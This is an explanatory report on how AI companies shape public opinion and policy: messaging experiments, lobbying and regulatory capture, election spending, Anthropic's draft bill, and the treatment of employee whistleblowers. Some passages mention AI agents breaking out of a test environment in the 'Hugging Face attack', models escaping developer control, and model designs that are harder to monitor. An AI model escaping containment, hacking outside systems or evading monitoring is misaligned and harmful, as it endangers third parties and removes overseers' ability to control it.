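Experiments can measure a message's effect because researchers decide who sees it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Two were in the United States, and one was split equally between the United States and Britain. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

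Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating. A dash means no comparable rating was reported for that experiment.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
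| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was small, since 0.28 is only 7% of the distance from the bottom to the top of a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for the likelihood that some results would look significant by chance. Both increases in the first row remained statistically significant after the adjustment, as did the 0.18 increase in the second.

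The experiments are good evidence that warnings of catastrophe do not have a large effect in distracting individuals from AI's present harms, at least straight after they read a few headlines. Such distraction should have reduced concern about those harms. The best sign of this was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

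A focus on extinction could still distract institutions. A legislature has limited time, and a foundation that funds research on extinction might have less money for research on bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against distraction in individuals, but describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

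*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which messages might move people to act. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A company that wanted to frighten the general public would do better talking about unemployment than extinction. This counts against the idea that companies use extinction warnings to stir up the public, but the warnings could still be marketing aimed at investors, customers or officials.

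Neither study measured the effect of a company's own messages. People might trust a company's warning more because it seems to go against the company's interests, or less because they suspect a sales pitch. The positive headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used described AI's benefits, so they did not test the effect of a company saying it has AI's dangers under control. The reports on Build American AI and the influencers give figures for money, views, sign-ups and posts, none of which shows a change in belief.

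A better experiment would show the same warning to three randomly chosen groups, attributing it to a frontier developer for one, a university scientist for another and a government agency for the third. A fourth group would see no warning. Researchers would question everyone immediately and again several weeks later to see whether the source mattered and whether any effect lasted. They could test reassuring messages the same way, and test advertising by showing it in randomly chosen towns but not in others.

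## How do AI companies influence lawmakers?

AI companies can shape policy without changing public opinion, by persuading the much smaller number of people who write the rules. Lawmakers often need the companies' help because the companies know more about frontier AI than most people in government. The danger is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

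### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, a law that companies helped to write is capture only if it goes against the public interest.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. In his model, established companies seek strict rules, such as licensing, to keep out new competitors. Wei and colleagues say capture can also result in rules that are too weak, rules that nobody enforces or no rules at all.

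In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The experts looked at a list of possible routes of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

| Route | How it can work | Interviews (of 17) |
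|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies tell lawmakers that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academia | Companies fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
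| Media | Companies shape the news that lawmakers read | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Investors promise money to candidates who oppose regulation | 4 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews covered the use of rules to hold back competitors, and one expert thought such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy.

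These are opinions from a small sample, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The low figure for donations is also out of date, since the AI super PACs did not exist at the time. A more serious problem is that the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about what regulation is for will also disagree about whether a particular law is evidence of capture.

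In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of tactics that can lead to regulatory capture. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Their list of tactics is very broad and includes contentious readings of copyright and privacy law. They say their study does not measure how much capture occurs, so it is better evidence of which tactics companies use than of whether those tactics work.

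*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. The paper also argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from lawyers, schools, healthcare providers and others whose work AI threatens. If those groups captured the regulator, regulation could become too strict.

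### Expertise and distortion

Wei and colleagues think some industry participation is desirable because it gives officials technical knowledge they lack. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supplying this knowledge have their own interests at stake. The same testimony can both inform and mislead lawmakers. One interviewee recalled a congressional hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange's experts mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company.

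A company can distort the evidence without saying anything false. Interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that companies publicised responsible uses of AI to suggest that regulation was unnecessary. Companies could also steer a debate towards technical details for which they had all the figures. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

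To tell expertise from distortion, it helps to ask whether officials can check a company's evidence independently and whether the company has included results that count against its position. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview does well at including unfavorable results, because it describes embarrassing incidents, but less well at letting officials check its evidence independently.

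Researchers can see some of what companies tell officials by reading public comments. US agencies usually have to invite comments before they make a rule, and anyone can send one. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information to find out whether businesses were overwhelming officials with technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

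This is evidence against the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone, but it provides little information about private meetings, which leave no comparable record. Counting citations also doesn't show whether the cited evidence was accurate or whether officials acted on it. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. A short comment from a large employer may influence officials even if it cites no evidence.

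### How much companies spend on lobbying

Official registers record part of this activity. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024, although that covered every subject it lobbied on. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It also spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting data-centre development in California.

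Industry employs far more AI lobbyists than its critics do. The number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. In the European Union, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, used the EU's register to estimate that digital companies spent €151 million a year on lobbying there.

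These figures measure companies' effort rather than their influence, and a company may spend most when it is losing. They also leave out research grants, executives' essays and election spending.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act applied its strictest duties to "high-risk" uses such as hiring. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to decide what to do about general-purpose models, which can serve almost any use.

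Sam Altman toured the world in 2023 calling for AI regulation. That June, Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI told Time that policymakers had asked for its views. Altman had also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

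OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since a model that suggests recipes does not need the same controls as one that rejects job applicants. Adopting it would also have benefited OpenAI by moving much of the burden from the developer to the businesses using its models. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act did not treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk, but it added duties for developers of foundation models.

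The lobbying then moved to national governments. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become a shareholder and adviser of the French AI company Mistral. Wei and colleagues report that he had been known as a critic of the technology industry, but now lobbied for a provision that would exempt Mistral from requirements. Their interviewees also described industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

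The agreement that negotiators reached in December kept legal duties for general-purpose models despite opposition, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. It partially exempted open-source developers. Companies therefore seem to have helped narrow the law without stopping it, though some governments may have wanted to protect national companies anyway.

Lobbying continued after the act passed. Birhane and colleagues say that industry took part in drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models, and that officials weakened the code at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

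### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the bill, companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have had to follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his AI safety bill, SB 1047. Kwon said that Congress should make rules for frontier AI, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, replied that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when a real bill appeared.

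A company can want a federal licence and oppose a state law without strictly contradicting itself. But Congress was not close to passing an equivalent of SB 1047, so defeating the bill meant there would be no such law for the time being.

Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse a model. Wiener replied that the bill's criminal penalty was for knowingly lying to the state. Lawmakers could check both claims against the bill's text.

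The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This reasoning resembles the industry's argument for regulating uses instead of models, but it could also support a broader law. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill. The public record shows that the governor paid attention to companies, but not that they changed his mind.

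### Subpoenas to critics

Companies can also pressure their critics. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the non-profit Encode. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 and was working on its narrower successor, SB 53. Calvin said that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. In October, NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits critical of the company had received subpoenas.

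OpenAI issued the subpoenas while fighting a lawsuit in which Elon Musk was trying to stop it from restructuring its business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. Jason Kwon said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode.

The lawsuit gave OpenAI a fair reason to ask about money and contacts with Musk, but a much weaker one to ask for conversations with legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a broad subpoena is expensive for a small organisation, and the risk of receiving one could discourage others from criticising the company.

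### The 2026 elections

By 2026, AI executives and investors were also spending heavily on elections. The two main networks of super PACs were Leading the Future, which opposed strict regulation, and Public First, which supported it. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same amount. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic donated to an associated non-profit and, according to Sledge, required that none of the money go towards elections.

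Reports of the two sides' spending differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) combines spending by AI groups with spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which was much higher.

| Reported total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Both AI networks' spending in the primaries |
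| $79 million | White's tracker, as Stan reports | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| About $117 million | NDTV Profit's figures for the two networks, added together | At least $54 million from Leading the Future and more than $63 million from Public First |
| $250 million | White | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

White attributes $170 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI and fits the tracker's total. The $117 million is harder to reconcile with that total. It includes some spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor, and a figure that Public First supplied itself. The rest of the gap may come from overheads, other state races or different ways of counting. The $140 million that Leading the Future announced early in the campaign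 was a commitment, and the network finished with just over $20 million unspent.

Meta ran a separate political operation. The company put in $65 million and later took back $25 million, according to a report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his support. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

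Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but this is poor evidence that its money decided the race, since the other side spent almost twice as much. Voters didn't clearly reject AI regulation either, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. NDTV Profit reports that the group lost a second $25 million donation, which Brockman cancelled after OpenAI employees objected.

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time of NDTV Profit's count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its spending was more effective. If a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning without its help, it can expect about 39 victories even if its advertising has no effect.

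Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, claimed to have won about 92% of its races. According to White, it won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

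Competitive races are a better test, but they still don't show what would have happened without the money. Donors may also want influence over lawmakers who were always going to win, since those lawmakers can still be grateful for support or fear being targeted as Bores was. The results so far suggest that donors can't rely on gratitude. Byron Donalds, who won in Florida with Leading the Future's help, supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

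Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that opponents of regulation could still block an AI law with a minority of senators, because it would need 60 votes. Supporters of regulation gained some experienced legislators. Public First helped Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who had led work on Colorado's AI law, win House seats.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft surprised many of the company's allies because it included preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that Anthropic had lobbied in May 2025 against a federal measure that would have prevented states from regulating AI.

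Anthropic's public proposals became stricter between 2025 and 2026. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company asked for "lightweight and flexible" disclosure rules. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it said that transparency was no longer enough. Amodei said the risks were now clear and compared the regulation he wanted to that for aircraft.

| | July 2025 proposal | June 2026 framework | Leaked draft bill |
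|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Safety frameworks and system cards, with a ban on lying about compliance | The same documents plus regular risk reports | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports to the Commerce Department |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | At least one qualified evaluator, with government and industry setting standards | Evaluators who register with Commerce but need no licence |
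| Power to block a model | None | Government may block or deter dangerous deployments | Commerce must persuade a federal judge |
| State law | States could adopt the proposal themselves | No preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

Under the draft, a judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones objected that this left out smaller disasters and other harms, such as AI-powered fraud.

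In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. A judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, but Calvin noted that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft would also stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks and prevent the Commerce Department from strengthening the standards later.

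Bullock nevertheless called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said other frontier developers had done less. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as adding that someone who cared about safety might still want to limit the government's emergency powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon had banned it in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and export restrictions had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June. Mowshowitz was harsher. He thought the draft might be worse than nothing and concluded that Anthropic feared being regulated more than it feared a government too weak to regulate everyone.

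Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, publicly defended the draft. He said that congressional offices had asked to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Its risk thresholds came from California law. The power to halt a model would cover models in internal use as well as public releases, and a court would guard against its abuse. Developers would also have to report any model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz agreed that the power over internal use was a big improvement.

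Cimino's defence of the bill is weakest on preemption. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, yet the draft omitted the standards for evaluators that Anthropic had called for in that framework. Cimino also said the bill would leave the government's other national security powers in place, but this seems to conflict with a clause barring every other agency from suspending a model.

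Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, reports that the company called its preemption wording "not precise enough". Cimino said the new version would clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also promised proposals on requirements for evaluators, but defended the role of the courts. He said Anthropic was still considering how to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

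Amodei went further on November 30, when he published five principles for legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and states could pass stricter laws than the federal minimum. These provisions would meet two of the main objections to the leaked draft if Anthropic includes them in the new text it gives lawmakers. Some critics wanted much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

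Amodei also proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait. It has a fair reason to do less voluntarily than it wants the law to require of everyone, since a company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals.

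## What happens when employees speak out?

Employees can contradict what a company tells lawmakers and the public, but they depend on the company for their income. In 2024, journalists discovered that OpenAI had used this dependence to discourage employees from criticising it, even after they left.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that becomes theirs, or "vests", over several years. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

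Vox revealed the terms that month. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, which helps explain why the public hadn't heard of it. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents that gave OpenAI a similar power over equity. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he knew how managers were using the power. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit papers, promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former employees from their agreements.

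OpenAI's threat to take people's equity could have kept them quiet even if the company never carried it out. People who stayed silent to protect their money left no public record of it, so nobody knows how many there were.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley then also wrote to the company. This complaint was more serious than the one about criticism, because federal rules do not allow companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the regulator. In another letter that year, Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation,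 and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. This fits the signatories' claim that staff feared retaliation.

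They argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, weak duties to share risk information with governments and no duty to share it with civil society. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, employees would be among the few people able to hold them to account. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
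2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

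The fourth principle is the most controversial because it would sometimes excuse an employee for breaking a promise of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, before going public. Where there was no such process, they wanted employees to remain free to go straight to the public.

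The letter requires the process to be verifiably anonymous and to reach people outside the company, which partly answers a company that objects that each employee could decide whether its process is adequate. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff, but a hotline that led only to the company would not meet this standard. It is harder to tell when a process has failed. A regulator might investigate a warning and reasonably conclude that the employee was wrong, and the signatories gave no test for distinguishing that from a failure.

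### Dangers that are not yet illegal

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal activity. Congress passed one such law after the accounting fraud at Enron, an energy company, and another after the 2008 financial crisis. The Right to Warn signatories said these protections were insufficient because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower protections, use the Hugging Face attack as an example. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised in advance that the company's agents might break out of their test environment, and had warned a government agency. Because no agent had hacked anyone yet, the employee would have been reporting a danger rather than a crime, and it is unclear whether American law would have protected the report. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial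 and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

New AI laws are narrowing this gap. If a law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, ignoring the framework becomes a violation that an employee can report. Such a law helps less with dangers that neither the legislature nor the company foresaw.

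Even a clear legal right is of limited use to employees who cannot prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the allegation. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern, but say that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

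### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their main request, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that the signatories wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one.

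Senior executives were among those who signed the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the number of signatories at 1,224 a day later. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the statement.

That is more than 90 times the number who signed the Right to Warn letter, but it does not mean that employees had become much freer to criticise their employers. The 2024 signatories accused companies of silencing staff. The 2026 signatories asked a government for help, and two of the largest developers agreed with them, so signing probably carried little risk. The statement is better evidence of what employees believe, and it shows that concern about the speed of AI development extends well beyond a few people who have quit. It doesn't show how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is, and most employees of these companies did not sign.

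### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superhuman AI that could improve itself. He also said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

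Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". The theory that companies warn about their products to advertise them does not fit him well, since he was leaving the industry and publicly calling his employer irresponsible.

According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May because he believed it was more transparent about safety. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Before resigning, he took his concerns to his managers and considered a job in safety research, but decided that even that work would make him "complicit in the race".

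On October 5, Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* quotes him as saying, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet". He thought that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help for a while, but that developers also needed to slow down. In The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, he complains that AI companies release things, wait for them to break and then fix them. He considers this acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for such a powerful technology.

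Coxon told the council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. The council asked company representatives for their own estimates. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that a chance of 1%, 10% or 20% would be equally unacceptable. She also said it was important that as many people as possible benefit from the technology. Her open disagreement with Coxon was therefore less about whether a catastrophe was possible than about whether companies could responsibly continue at their current speed.

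Through his work, Coxon knew first-hand how two companies built their models and how his colleagues talked about the danger. He was less able to judge how Anthropic monitored its finished models, and he had worked there for only about four months. The main incident he cited, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public. His testimony is good evidence that an experienced researcher found the companies' conduct alarming enough to resign, but his estimate of the chance of disaster is a personal judgement.

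### The October 2026 firings

On October 1, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had contributed to a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. They had also warned colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

The most detailed account of what led to the firings is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid these harder-to-monitor designs. Balesni shared it inside OpenAI, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says the company authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about his version and that he removed company secrets before sending it. Korbak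 was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt was helping METR, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

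The researchers say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says a company official told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for spending months raising concerns about monitoring. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

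On October 8, the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being The Information's source and said board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

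OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with them that monitoring was important and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email itself. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

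Several important points remain unproven:

| Question | What the public record shows | What is unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers leak Astra's design to The Information? | Balesni says investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker. Greenblatt and the researchers deny leaking. | Who the source was |
| Did they give confidential information to Greenblatt or METR? | OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt. | What they said in the deleted messages, and whether any of it broke a rule |
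| Was their use of Signal a serious offence? | OpenAI had not approved it. Korbak says disappearing messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley. | Whether OpenAI treats other staff in the same way |
| Did OpenAI fire them for raising safety concerns? | They had raised concerns for months. OpenAI denies any connection. | Why OpenAI decided to fire them |

Each side's explanation could be partly true. Managers might find a real breach of policy and punish it more harshly because the people responsible had been difficult. The disappearing messages make this harder to resolve, because they might have supported either side. OpenAI says it normally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish personal details, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a serious accusation. An independent investigator could compare the evidence with the written policy,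 find out who made the decision and see how OpenAI had treated staff who used Signal for reasons unrelated to safety.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) accuses OpenAI of hypocrisy for promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, and one of his two co-authors, Alex Turner, is a former Google DeepMind researcher who also testified in New York. Their argument overlooks the fact that a promise to give evaluators access does not allow every employee to tell them everything. Anthropic, for example, told its staff to share information with METR but excluded the designs of its models. Still, a company that expects employees to work closely with outsiders should tell them clearly what they may share, and Korbak has asked for such rules.

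OpenAI had also fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 for an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. These cases might reflect hostility to safety research. Or safety researchers might talk to outsiders more than most employees do, which would make them more likely to break secrecy rules or come under suspicion.

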